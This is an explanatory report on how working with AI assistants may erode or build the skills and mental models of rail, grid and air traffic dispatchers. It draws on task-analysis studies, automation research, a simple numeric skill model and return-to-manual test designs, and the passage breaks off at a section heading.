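# How AI assistance changes dispatchers' skills and mental models over time

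## Dispatcher work, AI assistance and what can be learned from it

Dispatchers direct traffic, power flows or response vehicles across a network from a control room. They include rail traffic controllers, power grid operators, air traffic controllers, the flight dispatchers who plan and follow airline flights, and the call handlers who send out ambulances and fire engines. For decades, software that mostly follows fixed rules has helped them by raising alarms, tracking positions and setting signals on command. Railways, grid companies and air traffic organisations are now developing assistants that use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict how a disruption will spread and to propose a response.

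A dispatcher who works with an AI assistant for months or years may adopt some of its better ideas, lose skills she no longer uses, or come to understand her network differently. Few researchers have followed dispatchers long enough to find out which of these happens. Much of the evidence therefore comes from studies of older automation or other occupations, and each study's relevance to dispatchers depends on who the participants were, how long they used the aid and whether it was AI.

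### A blocked track

The following case is invented, but its train speeds come from a real US railway. At 7:40 a.m. a train driver reports a broken rail on one of two parallel tracks, and the dispatcher closes that track. Trains in both directions now have to share the other track for the ten miles between two junctions, West and East. A freight train is waiting at East to run to a yard just beyond West. A commuter train is coming the other way and should reach West at 7:58. Some of its passengers change at the next station for a branch train that leaves a few minutes later.

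At 30 mph the freight train needs 20 minutes for the ten miles. If it goes at once, it clears the track at 8:00 and the commuter train waits two minutes. If the dispatcher holds it, the commuter train crosses at 80 mph in seven and a half minutes, and the freight train leaves at about 8:06, 26 minutes late. Judged by delay alone, the freight train should go first. But suppose the switch into the yard sticks one time in five (a real dispatcher gave that figure for a yard he dealt with), and this train is so long that its tail blocks the junction when that happens. The commuter train then cannot move and misses the connection. On the other hand, the freight crew may be close to the 12-hour limit on its time on duty, and a 26-minute delay could put it over.

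While she weighs this, the dispatcher has people to call. Someone has to send out a repair crew, and the crew will want to know when it can safely step onto the track. The dispatcher of the next territory needs to know that trains will arrive in a different order. The station needs to know about any platform change, because passengers waiting at the wrong platform board slowly.

### What the skill consists of

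The fullest description of this work is *Understanding How Train Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains*, a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration. Roth, Malsch and Multer (2001) used observation and interviews to find out what knowledge and judgement the job demands, a method called cognitive task analysis. In 1998 they sat beside dispatchers at an Amtrak centre in Boston, which mostly handled passenger trains, and a Conrail centre in Pittsburgh, which mostly handled freight. They also interviewed three experienced Boston dispatchers for about two hours each.

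Trains running on time gave these dispatchers little trouble because the timetable already set where they would meet. The hard part was handling unplanned events, which mostly meant working out when a train would arrive. The displays showed which block of track a train was in, but a block could be 5 to 20 miles long, and a stopped train looked the same as a moving one. Arrival times also depended on things the displays didn't show, such as ice on a platform or the driver's temperament. In one case, a dispatcher routed a passenger train around a special inspection car via an unusual platform. Nobody had told the passengers, and boarding them delayed the train by nine minutes.

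Experienced dispatchers coped by anticipating. They listened to radio conversations between other people, and when a conductor told his driver "OK out of New London", they compared the time with the timetable to work out the delay. In the blocked-track case, a dispatcher who hears that the commuter train has left its last stop eight minutes late knows that it cannot reach West before 8:06, which gives the freight train a window with six minutes to spare. Roth and colleagues saw dispatchers use such windows without waiting for a request. When a train ran late, the dispatchers called back a maintenance crew they had turned down earlier and offered it the track. They also planned for failure. One of them said, "You always leave yourself an out," which in the blocked-track case might mean asking the yard to try the switch before the freight train sets off.

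Other habits helped dispatchers remember details and save time. They wrote personal "cheat sheets" with the meeting points, crossings and phone numbers of their own territory. They filled in authorisation forms during quiet minutes, leaving the start time blank, to even out their workload. They gave a maintenance crew as much track as possible at once to avoid a second call. Calls were their heaviest load, and one dispatcher reported 178 in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.7 minutes.

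Much of the skill was in coordinating with other people. In *Understanding How Railroad Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains*, a 1999 conference paper from the same project, Roth, Malsch and colleagues describe dispatching as planning by a team spread across different places. They note that the industry did not widely recognise this and so did not train people for it. In one of their examples, a dispatcher overheard a flagman tell his crew that they could come out at a spot across a live track, which the flagman had never asked to have closed. The dispatcher set the signals to stop and called the flagman.

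The study is small and its equipment is old. The head of operations in Boston helped choose whom the researchers watched, and favoured experienced people who could explain their decisions. Nobody measured how well anyone performed. The study is a good guide to which skills dispatchers could lose or gain, and the Federal Railroad Administration drew on it in a much later report on railway teamwork, but it does not show how much of each skill a typical dispatcher has. Roth and colleagues also point out that some of these strategies exist only because the displays were poor. If a screen shows exactly where every train is, a dispatcher who stops listening for New London has lost a habit. Whether that matters depends on what else she used to hear on the radio and how often the screen fails.

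### Other control rooms

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) bears on how far this carries over to other networks. In a workshop with European operating organisations, including the Swiss and German railways and the French grid operator, the researchers compared rail, power grids and air traffic. They found that decisions in all three have similar features: little time, uncertain forecasts, several parties to coordinate, conflicting aims, and far more possible actions than anyone can try.

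A grid operator watches for lines that carry too much current, or would if another part of the grid failed. She can switch connections, change which power stations produce, or limit consumption. She has to start a remedy early enough for it to work before the deadline. If a line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes and a power station needs ten to respond, she has five minutes to decide. She can try an action in a simulation before she takes it, whereas the Boston rail dispatchers have to learn from experience what an action would do. In air traffic control, Mussi and colleagues look at the supervisors who split the airspace into sectors and merge them again as traffic and staffing change. These supervisors gather information from several separate systems.

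Flight dispatchers do much of their work before departure, when they set the route and fuel. They then follow the flight and advise the crew. Emergency call handlers send vehicles without a timetable, and at first most of what they know about the event comes from a frightened caller. A finding about one of these jobs is a reason to look for the same thing in another, but only weak evidence that it will be there.

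### From flagging a conflict to setting the signals

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. This definition fits software that sets signals. It is a poorer fit for an AI system that compares thousands of reroutings in a few seconds, because no dispatcher ever did that. Dispatchers can learn less from an assistant that only takes over their work than from one that finds things they never could.

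*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to classify assistants. It divides the work into four stages, and a system can automate each to a different degree. When choosing a plan, for instance, the system might list several, suggest one, apply one unless the dispatcher objects, or apply one without asking.

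| Stage | What an assistant could do with the blocked track | What the dispatcher still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Show the closed track and the commuter train's delay in one place | Works out what they mean together |
| Analysing it | Warn that both trains will need the same track at 7:58 | Looks for a way out |
| Choosing an action | Recommend holding the freight train until 8:06 | Accepts, changes or rejects the plan |
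| Carrying it out | Set the switches and signals and message the drivers | Watches, and steps in if something goes wrong |

The degree of automation is how much of this work the assistant does. It rises when the assistant covers a later stage as well as the earlier ones, and when it does more within a stage. Degrees can be ranked but have no units, and even the ranking is sometimes unclear. For example, there is no good answer to whether an excellent forecast without a recommendation is "more" automation than a crude forecast with a weak recommendation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who argue from complex work settings, also doubt that experimental data of this kind can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. The scale is much more useful for describing what an assistant does than for predicting how it will affect the person using it.

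Today's tools differ in their degree of automation. The Association of American Railroads, in *Freight Rail Dispatching Technology & Network Management*, describes software that suggests routes, sequences trains and previews scenarios while the dispatcher decides. This is the freight industry's account, and it does not mention AI. Mussi and colleagues describe two ways railways are exploring the use of AI. In the first, the system detects the problem, decides and acts, and a supervisor adjusts its settings, such as which trains take priority. In the second, dispatcher and assistant work on the plan together, and either can propose while the other checks. A dispatcher who makes a plan and has the software check it for problems gets different practice from one who reads and approves the software's plan, and the degree of automation alone does not capture that difference.

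### Gaining skill, losing it, never acquiring it

Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. The question here is how much of that change remains when the assistant is off. Three of the four terms below refer to *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does the task without the assistant.

*Skill transfer* is a gain in unaided performance that comes from having worked with the assistant. Suppose a dispatcher has always held freight trains when a passenger train was due within half an hour. For months the assistant recommends sending them ahead whenever the passenger train is late further up the line. She starts to check for those delays herself, and one night when the software is down, she sees on her own that there is time to send a freight train ahead. If a colleague without the assistant improved just as much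 over the same months, the dispatcher's gain came from experience and isn't skill transfer.

*Deskilling* is a decline in unaided performance caused by working with an assistant. For example, a dispatcher who could once work out the times 8:00 and 8:06 in her head now needs several minutes, or forgets to ask how long the freight train is.

*Upskilling inhibition* is the failure to acquire a skill because the assistant does the work that would have taught it. A newcomer who has only ever approved the assistant's meeting points may never learn to find them herself. Testing her before and after a year with the assistant would show no decline, because she never had the skill, so a study that measures only decline will miss this failure.

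Automation can remove a place to learn even when no AI is involved, as happened on American railways. Dispatchers there used to be recruited from tower operators, who set signals and switches by hand for one stretch of line. They needed at least five years in that job, during which dispatchers gave them simple dispatching tasks. Automatic signal control eliminated the towers. Roth and colleagues report that by the time of the task analysis, recruits came "off the street". They had about eight weeks of classes and two weeks on a simulator, which taught them how to operate the displays, and then spent 6 to 12 weeks beside an experienced dispatcher who explained things when there was time. Dispatchers had less time than before because the tower operators had also screened calls. One dispatcher who had started with nine tower operators now took every call himself. The experienced staff thought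 the new training was inadequate, but nobody compared the two generations at work, so it is unclear how much skill was lost.

*New understanding* is knowledge about the network or its possible solutions that the dispatcher did not have before using the assistant. Trains change tracks at 15 to 80 mph, depending on the junction. An assistant might repeatedly propose that a late train change tracks at a fast junction in the neighbouring territory, where the dispatcher had never thought to look. She now knows the option exists, but she may still be unable to judge by herself when it would help, so her understanding can grow while her unaided performance stays the same.

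### What the dispatcher knows and what she sees

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how something works, which she uses to explain it and predict what it will do. A dispatcher with an AI assistant needs a model of the network, which includes the slow freight train and the yard switch that sticks. She also needs a model of the assistant, which covers what data it uses and where it tends to go wrong. For example, it may have no record of the sticking switch. Dispatchers needed this second kind of model even for the Boston displays, which showed how many minutes late a train was. The figure changed only when the train passed certain points, and it was wrong whenever someone had typed in the wrong scheduled time.

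Mussi and colleagues note that learning to work with AI involves both models. They put some hope in *co-learning*, in which the operator and the AI are each meant to improve by working with the other, but they add that real examples are still few. One model can improve without the other. A dispatcher can become very good at spotting the assistant's mistakes, and so get better results with it every month, while her mental model of the railway stays the same.

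*Situation awareness* concerns the present moment. *Situational Awareness* (IEEE) describes the three levels in common use, which come from Endsley's model. The dispatcher perceives that one track is closed and that a freight train is waiting at East. She comprehends that two trains now need the same ten miles. She projects that the first will clear that stretch at 8:00 and the second will arrive at 7:58. She uses her mental models, which last from shift to shift, to get from the first level to the third.

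Each level depends on the ones below it, so a ready-made projection is convenient but a little risky. Floodwater over the rails can make an empty track show up as occupied. A forecast based on that signal will be wrong, and a dispatcher who reads only the forecast has no way to notice the error.

### Two dispatchers, one result

Suppose the 7:40 situation occurs on two different days, with a different dispatcher each day but the same assistant. Both times the assistant recommends holding the freight train until 8:06, and the dispatcher accepts within a minute. The commuter train runs on time, the passengers make their connection, and the freight train leaves 26 minutes late, so the records of the two mornings are identical.

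The first dispatcher had reached the same plan herself because she remembered the yard switch, while the second just pressed the button to accept it. Without the assistant, the first will hold the freight train again, but the second may well compare two minutes with 26 and send it. Delay figures don't show this difference because they measure the person and the software together. If delays fall over a year, the dispatcher may have learned something, or the supplier may have improved the software while her own skill declined. Bad results are also ambiguous, because a capable dispatcher in a hurry can accept a poor plan that she would never have made herself.

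Rejected plans provide a little more evidence of what a dispatcher knows. If she turns down a recommended plan because of the yard switch, she has shown that she knows about the switch. But this evidence is rare when the assistant is good, because she seldom disagrees with it. Finding out what she can do alone requires a *return-to-manual test*, which measures her unaided performance after a period of working with the assistant.

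## Why assistance might weaken or build skill

The argument that automation erodes skill goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. It looked at systems that a computer ran while a person watched and took over when something went wrong. The argument that assistance builds skill is newer and has less support. Both depend on what the operator still does and thinks about once the assistant handles most cases.

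### How the practice disappears

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. For a dispatcher, the important loss is practice with small disruptions, such as a train six minutes late or a maintenance crew that wants a siding for a quarter of an hour, since trains running on time never took much skill. An assistant may handle these disruptions perfectly well, but when the dispatcher handled them herself, she had to work out when a late train would reach a junction. She needs that same skill when a rail breaks.

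Bainbridge gives two reasons why the skill then fades. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also improve their knowledge of how a process behaves only by applying it and seeing whether it worked. A dispatcher who sends a freight train ahead and sees the commuter train wait five minutes, instead of the two she expected, learns something about that freight train. If software made the decision, she may never compare the expected wait with the actual one. Bainbridge doubted that classes could replace this experience, because people forget theory they have had no chance to apply.

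Her clearest example concerns manual control. An experienced plant operator moves the process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. For dispatchers, who don't steer trains by hand, the nearest equivalent is rerouting one train, finding that it blocks another, and having to reroute that one too.

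The cases that still reach the operator are hard ones. She takes over because something has gone wrong, often something unusual, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Instead, she is likely to be less skilled and to have more phone calls to handle. The most successful systems may also need the most operator training, because an assistant that fails only twice a year doesn't keep operators in practice. One that fails several times a shift does, though it is a nuisance.

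A dispatcher who struggles to take over from an assistant has not necessarily lost skill, though. Operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, and this picture takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. A dispatcher whose assistant fails may struggle at first because she hadn't been following the trains, but be as good as ever an hour later.

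Bainbridge cites studies for several steps of this argument, but she did not follow operators for years to see whether their skill fell. She reports only "some concern" that operators of her day were relying on manual experience their successors would lack. The weakest step is probably the assumption that easy cases train people for hard ones. This is plausible for train arrival times but less so for restarting a power grid after a blackout, since years of routine switching may teach a grid operator little about how to do it.

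### Advice and the practice of deciding

Many assistants only recommend, and the dispatcher still decides. Bainbridge thought that this kind of arrangement would not keep a person in practice. In her view, someone following advice reacts more slowly and acts less coherently than someone who worked out the sequence herself, and meanwhile "he is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". A dispatcher who approves "hold the freight train until 8:06" forty times gets practice in approving recommendations but not in working them out.

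Bainbridge had a similar worry about good displays. Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they process its meaning, so she speculated about how much an operator would learn about a plant from a display so clear that it needed no thought. If thinking maintains a skill, handling cases unaided is only one way to maintain it. Dispatchers could also learn from a case that the assistant solves, provided that they think about it.

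### What changes when the system learns

Forty years later, Mica Endsley, the engineer who developed the three-level account of situation awareness, argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that all the problems Bainbridge described, including deskilling, apply to AI. Endsley also added others that come from how modern AI works.

A system that has learned from data lacks the distinct rules that engineers can usually use to explain a rule-based system, and even its developers often don't know which features of a situation it uses. The operator has to build her mental model of the system by watching what it does. Endsley cites research in which people who did this often formed badly wrong models and kept them.

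The system may also change. Suppose a dispatcher has noticed over several months that the assistant's forecasts leave out delays from a sticking yard switch, so she adds a few minutes to them. Then the supplier retrains the assistant on data that includes those delays. Nothing on her screen shows the change, so she keeps making a correction that used to be right, and the plan now counts the delay twice.

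People often cope with an unreliable aid by watching it more closely when they expect trouble. This only works if they notice when they have lost track of the situation, and Endsley argues that they are bad at this. She cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with their measured awareness. People presumably also have trouble noticing when their skills decline. A dispatcher who doesn't realise that her arrival estimates have become worse has no reason to ask for practice.

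Endsley also notes that people start from a recommendation and then look for reasons to agree or disagree with it, rather than judging independently. Even a dispatcher who checks every plan may therefore skip working one out from scratch, which she has to do when the assistant is off.

One of Endsley's ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, relied on the chatbots of early 2023 and is now out of date. The other ironies don't depend on it, and several get worse as AI improves. A more serious limitation, which Endsley acknowledges, is that relatively little research had looked at how AI affects the skills people need. She extends Bainbridge's work to AI by reasoning from older automation, supported by studies of attention and trust.

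### What an assistant could teach

An assistant will sometimes propose a rerouting that no dispatcher on the shift has tried. It can warn a dispatcher of a conflict half an hour before she would have seen it, and she can then look back for the sign she missed. It can also give feedback that the job rarely provides. A dispatcher who holds a freight train never sees what would have happened if she had let it go, but software could show her by replaying the situation with the other choice.

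Sellen and Horvitz (2023), both Microsoft researchers, make a general case in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* that a well-designed AI system can build skills, though they accept Bainbridge's warning about deskilling. They recommend designing the system as a coach, so that users keep what they have learned when it is off. They also point out that people come to understand a system by interacting with it continuously. These points are advice to designers, with teaching software as the main example, and are not evidence that operators learn this way. Sellen and Horvitz also ask whether people will develop only a shallow understanding of work that an AI does for them.

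Assistance might also give dispatchers time to think. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study in which pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported more planning when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them from the controls. But they reported less planning with the autopilot on in abnormal weather and similar conditions, presumably because it was handling those conditions for them. Similarly, an assistant could give a dispatcher who takes a call every 2.7 minutes ten minutes to study the blocked track, but it could also remove her reason to study it.

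All of these benefits depend on her thinking the case through. With the blocked track, that means asking why the plan includes a 26-minute delay to avoid a two-minute one, and remembering the length of the train and the yard switch. If she only notes that the assistant tends to hold freight trains, she learns a habit that will be wrong whenever the freight train is short. The opacity Endsley describes also does harm here, because a dispatcher who cannot see the reasons for a plan can copy it but has a hard time learning when to use it.

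### Novices and experts

If Bainbridge is right, an expert loses skill slowly from a high starting point, and some evidence from medicine fits this. A novice has little skill to lose, but using the assistant may keep her from building more, which is called upskilling inhibition. She may not notice this for years, because on most days the assistant's help makes up for the skill she lacks.

If the argument for gain is right, novices should benefit most, since nearly every plan they see is better than their own. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) builds a version of this into a mathematical model of how firms divide work between people and AI, in which keeping workers involved builds the most skill in those furthest below the AI. In practice, novices may not know enough to see why a plan is good. Experts do, but most plans match what they would have done, so they can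 learn only from the few that differ from their own.

The two arguments conflict directly for novices, because the assistant either replaces their training or speeds it up. They conflict less for experts, who can lose an old skill while gaining new understanding.

### An illustration in numbers

Huang and Vishnoi (2026) give equations that make the disagreement precise in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Their model is deliberately simple, and they did not fit it to data on people. The numbers below are invented and show only how the parts of the argument interact.

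Let $S$ be the dispatcher's unaided skill, from 0 to 1. Each month she gains a share $G$ of what she has yet to learn and loses a share $D$ of what she has:

$$\text{monthly change in } S = G(1-S) - D\,S$$

Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

$$S^* = \frac{G}{G+D}, \qquad G = g\,u + h\,e\,(1-u), \qquad D = d\,(1-u)$$

Here $u$ is the share of cases she handles unaided, and $e$ is the share of aided cases she thinks through. The rates $g$ and $h$ describe how much she learns from unaided cases and from thought-through aided ones, and $d$ describes how fast her skill fades without practice. Huang and Vishnoi derive the same settling point for a fixed level of reliance, if their model includes its optional term for learning from the AI and the AI is assumed to be perfect. Their equations also slow all change near 0 and 1, which affects how long she takes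 to reach the settling point but not where it is.

Suppose $g=0.10$, $h=0.05$, $d=0.02$ and $u=0.2$, so the dispatcher handles one case in five herself. If she thinks through none of the others, $G$ is 0.02, $D$ is 0.016, and her skill settles at 0.02/0.036, or about 0.56. If she thinks through half of them, $G$ doubles to 0.04 and her skill settles at about 0.71.

| | Novice, starting at 0.10, after a year | Expert, starting at 0.90, after a year | Where both settle |
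|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Assistant, thinks through no aided cases | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Assistant, thinks through half | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Assistant, thinks through all | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The same assistant raises the novice's skill and lowers the expert's, because the expert has much to forget and little left to learn. Anyone who tested only the novice, before and after, would see her skill more than double and might credit the assistant. But she would have reached a skill level of 0.75 without it, so she learned much less than she would have unassisted, an effect called upskilling inhibition.

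These results assume that an aided case, even when the dispatcher thinks it through, teaches half as much as an unaided one. An enthusiast for AI coaching might instead assume that it teaches three times as much as an unaided one ($h=0.30$), because the assistant shows her better plans than she would have found. In that case, if she thinks through half of the aided cases, the novice reaches 0.79 after a year and is ahead of her unaided colleague, while the expert stays almost exactly at 0.90. In this model, a complete beginner starts out learning faster with the assistant whenever $h$ times $e$ is greater than $g$, so the dispute about novices depends on how much an aided case teaches and how often people think it through. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate such rates from repeated tasks, but they demonstrate the method on made-up data.

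In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, learning from a mediocre assistant can lower a person's skill, because it pulls her towards the AI's level. With the original rates and an assistant whose skill is 0.5, a dispatcher who thinks through half of its plans settles at a skill of 0.54, slightly worse than if she had ignored them. This seems realistic for a novice who can't tell a poor plan from a good one, but less so for an expert, who might learn something from working out why a plan is bad.

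So far the dispatcher's reliance has stayed fixed, but Huang and Vishnoi focus mainly on people who hand over more work whenever the AI does better than they do. With the original rates and no thinking, an expert keeps her skill at 0.90 only if she handles about 64% of cases herself. If the assistant is also at 0.90, an expert who handles fewer cases than that falls behind it, hands over more, and ends up relying on it for everything, while one who handles more pulls ahead and gradually stops using it. A more capable assistant can lead to full reliance from more starting points, and a beginner can end up there after starting with quite modest reliance. Neither extreme looks much like a control room, where the company often decides how much the software does, but the mechanism is plausible wherever dispatchers can choose.

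### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission biases it against finding that assistance builds skill. In the model, unaided practice eventually brings anyone to a skill of 1, so an assistant can at best speed up learning. It can't teach a dispatcher anything she would not have found by herself, though that kind of new understanding was one of the main reasons to expect a benefit.

A single number also combines skills that may change separately. One version of Huang and Vishnoi's model has two skills that fade at different speeds, but a dispatcher has more than two. She might keep her ability to calm an angry station manager while losing her intuition about freight trains. The number also can't show that she has learned something false. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) note that operators' mental models develop through repeated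 interaction and can acquire incorrect beliefs in the process.

The model weights all cases equally, but Bainbridge argued that the assistant handles the easy ones. The fifth of cases left to the dispatcher might be floods and broken rails, which could teach her a great deal or leave her no time to learn.

It also treats the share of cases she thinks through as a fixed habit, although the assistant probably affects it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models people as putting in only as much effort as is worthwhile for the current task, so more help tends to mean less learning. More encouragingly, workers in Singh and colleagues' model build skill best with a system that mostly works but sometimes fails, because a system that never fails gives them no failures to stay ready for. No railway would make its software fail on purpose, and Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would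 destroy operators' trust. Still, the model suggests that the first, imperfect years with an assistant may be better for dispatchers' skills than the later ones.

Finally, the dispatcher in the model works alone. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models a population whose members imitate their more successful colleagues. Two groups with the same average skill and the same use of AI can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the experts are among the users. If the AI has a temporary advantage, a group can also remain dependent on it after the advantage has gone. Control-room trainees also learn by sitting beside an experienced colleague. If that colleague's skill has slipped from 0.90 to 0.56, the trainee will probably learn less from her own unaided cases as well.

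## How changes in skill and understanding are measured

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an assistant's effect on skill depended largely on how much people learn from cases they handle with its help and how fast unused skill fades. A railway's delay figures don't measure either, so researchers have to switch the assistant off, observe how dispatchers perform, and then work out how much of that performance is due to having used it.

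### A return-to-manual test in numbers

Suppose a railway is about to introduce an AI assistant. Researchers first test all its dispatchers on a simulator without the assistant and score them from 0 to 100. Half of the dispatchers then work with the assistant for a year while the rest work without it, and the researchers test everyone again without the assistant.

| Group | Before | After a year | Change |
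|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the assistant | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Worked without it | 79 | 78 | −1 |

$$\text{estimated effect} = (74-80)-(78-79) = -5$$

The dispatchers who used the assistant lost six points. Those who worked without it lost one, perhaps because the year had few disruptions to practise on, so only five of the six points can be attributed to the assistant.

Each part of this design is necessary. Without the first test, the researchers would have only the final scores of 74 and 78 and could not tell whether the groups had started out equal. Without the comparison group, they would report a loss of six points. If they tested people only with the assistant on, the assisted group might score 90, and the year would look like a success.

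The same subtraction works for trainees. If assisted trainees' average score rises from 40 to 55 and unassisted trainees' from 41 to 68, the effect is 15 − 27, or −12. This is upskilling inhibition, even though both groups' averages rose. A positive result would be skill transfer.

The subtraction assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Assigning the assistant at random makes this plausible. A railway that chooses for itself may well start with the desk that most needs help, where dispatchers might have been improving or burning out anyway. A reasonable compromise is to give every desk the assistant eventually, but choose at random which desks get it a year early. Even then, an unassisted dispatcher may overhear a neighbour discussing the assistant's reroutings and pick up some of them, which makes the groups look more alike than they should.

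Researchers also have to decide whether an "unaided" test removes only the assistant's recommendations or its conflict warnings as well. The sensible choice is to leave whatever the dispatcher would still have in a real failure. A test that begins the moment the assistant fails also mixes lost skill with the problem Bainbridge described, that an operator who suddenly takes over lacks a current picture of the process. If a dispatcher does badly in a sudden takeover but well when she runs a whole simulated shift by herself, she still has the skill but didn't know the state of the traffic when she took over.

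Dispatching plans are hard to score because a problem rarely has one right answer. If delay minutes were the only measure, sending the freight train first would beat the better plan in the blocked-track case. Experienced instructors can judge plans more fairly, provided they don't know who had the assistant. Air traffic control already has a suitable standard. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assessed AI agents with a regulator-certified simulator curriculum used to train real controllers, and expert instructors took part in the evaluation. There is no obvious obstacle to giving the same assessments to controllers after a year with an assistant. The main worry is that a test for trainees may be too easy to reveal a small decline in an expert.

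### What can spoil the estimate

People tend to do better on a second test because they know the simulator. If dispatchers with and without the assistant gain equally from this, subtracting one group's change in score from the other's removes the effect. But an unaided test also gives dispatchers practice working without the assistant. Monthly testing gives the assisted group twelve such sessions a year, which may prevent the deskilling the researchers are trying to measure.

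An easier second test is also harmless if it raises everyone's score equally. If everyone gains four points, the groups finish at 78 and 82 and the effect is still −5. But if nearly everyone scores close to 100, the scores can't show a real difference. Easier cases during the year are a more serious problem. Dispatchers who get the assistant on a quiet branch line will handle fewer disruptions than their colleagues on the main line, so they would have lost practice even without the AI.

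How an experiment handles feedback can make the assistant look better than it is. At work, a dispatcher who sends the freight train ahead sees how long the commuter train waits. If participants in an experiment move on to the next case without seeing such results, the unassisted group learns less than it would on the job, so the assistant appears to reduce skill less than it really does. The assistant also looks too good if only its users see the best plan after each case, because a printed answer sheet might have provided the same benefit.

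Dropouts can hide most of an effect. Suppose three of the twelve people in the assisted group lose 15 points each and the other nine lose 3, which averages to the 6 points in the example. If the three find the work frustrating and transfer before the final test, the remaining nine show an average loss of 3 points, and the estimated effect shrinks from −5 to −2. Researchers should at least report the first scores of the people who left, though those can't show how far their scores fell afterwards.

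Finally, groups of dispatchers are usually small. Suppose that individual changes over the year have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 12 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of −5 points between the groups runs from about −12 to +2, so the data are compatible with both severe deskilling and a slight gain. With 50 in each group, it runs from about −8 to −2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, a study needs roughly 40 people per group, which is probably more than most control rooms could spare. A finding of "no significant deskilling" in a small study is therefore very weak evidence that skills didn't decline.

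### Familiar cases and new ones

A *retention test* repeats the same kind of task later. A *transfer test* uses a problem the person has not met before. (Despite the name, skill transfer can show up in either.)

A retention test might repeat the blocked-track problem after a month without the assistant, with the same long freight train, commuter train and unreliable yard switch. A dispatcher passes if she holds the freight train, but she might do so only because she remembers the answer or has noticed that the assistant tends to hold freight trains.

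A transfer test could use a freight train short enough that its tail clears the junction even if the switch sticks. The dispatcher should then send the freight train first, because the commuter train loses only two minutes. She will see this if she understood why the assistant held the long train, but if she only learned to hold freight trains, she will hold the short one too. A harder test could use a failed signal in another territory, where none of the answers she remembers apply.

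Transfer tests come closer to measuring what a dispatcher needs in an emergency, but a poor score is difficult to interpret. She may have learned nothing, or she may have learned something that doesn't extend to failed signals. Testing her on cases increasingly different from the familiar one would show how far her knowledge extends. Retention tests are better at detecting forgetting, because the task stays the same and only time has passed. The length of the gap matters a lot, because minutes after the last aided case the assistant's plan is still fresh in her memory, and a good score then is little evidence of how she will perform months later.

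### Finding out what a dispatcher understands

A drop in a dispatcher's score from 80 to 74 doesn't show what she has forgotten, and new understanding might not change her score at all. To identify these changes, researchers have to examine her mental models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists four that matter to an operator with an AI assistant: her models of the network, the AI, her own strengths and weaknesses, and how different people's decisions affect each other.

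The most direct method is to ask dispatchers for predictions, such as when a freight train will clear the track if it leaves now, or what the assistant will recommend if the commuter train is ten minutes late. Researchers can check the answers against the simulator and the software. If the assistant recommends holding the freight train in eight cases out of ten, someone who always answers "hold" scores 80% without understanding the assistant. The informative cases are those where the assistant does something unusual or makes a mistake. Predictions can also test a dispatcher's model of herself. If she expects to score 82 unaided and gets 74, she has lost more skill than she realizes. But a correct prediction doesn't show how she reached it, and she may have used a rule of thumb that will later fail.

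Causal maps show more of a dispatcher's reasoning. The dispatcher draws the factors that affect a delay, such as train length, the yard switch and the crew's hours, and connects them with arrows. Researchers compare her maps from before and after the year, or compare them with an expert's. A new arrow from the neighbouring territory's fast junction to the commuter train's delay would suggest new understanding, but she might only be repeating the assistant's explanations. An arrow also doesn't show whether she knows how large the effect is or when it applies.

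Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler, in *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, tried a related method on a dispatching scenario. From five two-hour interviews, they mapped the functions in the work, the information and knowledge each one needs, and where people acquire that knowledge. They report that novices rely more on formal procedures and experts more on tacit knowledge. Because tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, methods that depend on drawing or talking may miss important parts of an expert's skill. They also found the levels of the analysis hard to handle, because results could become too general or so detailed that the overall picture was lost. They mapped the work only once and so did not measure change, which would require repeating the interviews.

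Researchers can ask dispatchers to think aloud as they work, which records their reasoning as it happens. If a dispatcher says "that one's too long for the yard", researchers learn what she was considering, which they couldn't learn from a score. But people often don't mention steps that have become automatic, and talking can slow them down or make them more careful than usual. Thinking aloud is especially difficult for dispatchers because they spend much of the shift talking to other people. Researchers can instead play back a recording afterwards and ask the dispatcher what she was thinking, but she may give a tidier account because she now knows how the case turned out.

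To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask the dispatcher which track is closed, which trains will need the other one, and when the commuter train will reach West. These questions test perception, understanding and projection, and researchers can check the answers against the simulator. The method interrupts the work and is hardly possible with real trains. It also measures awareness at only one moment. A dispatcher can know where both trains are because the assistant has just displayed them, and still have a poor model of the railway. To measure the dispatcher's own ability, researchers have to ask the questions during an unaided test.

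### Why self-rated learning is weak evidence

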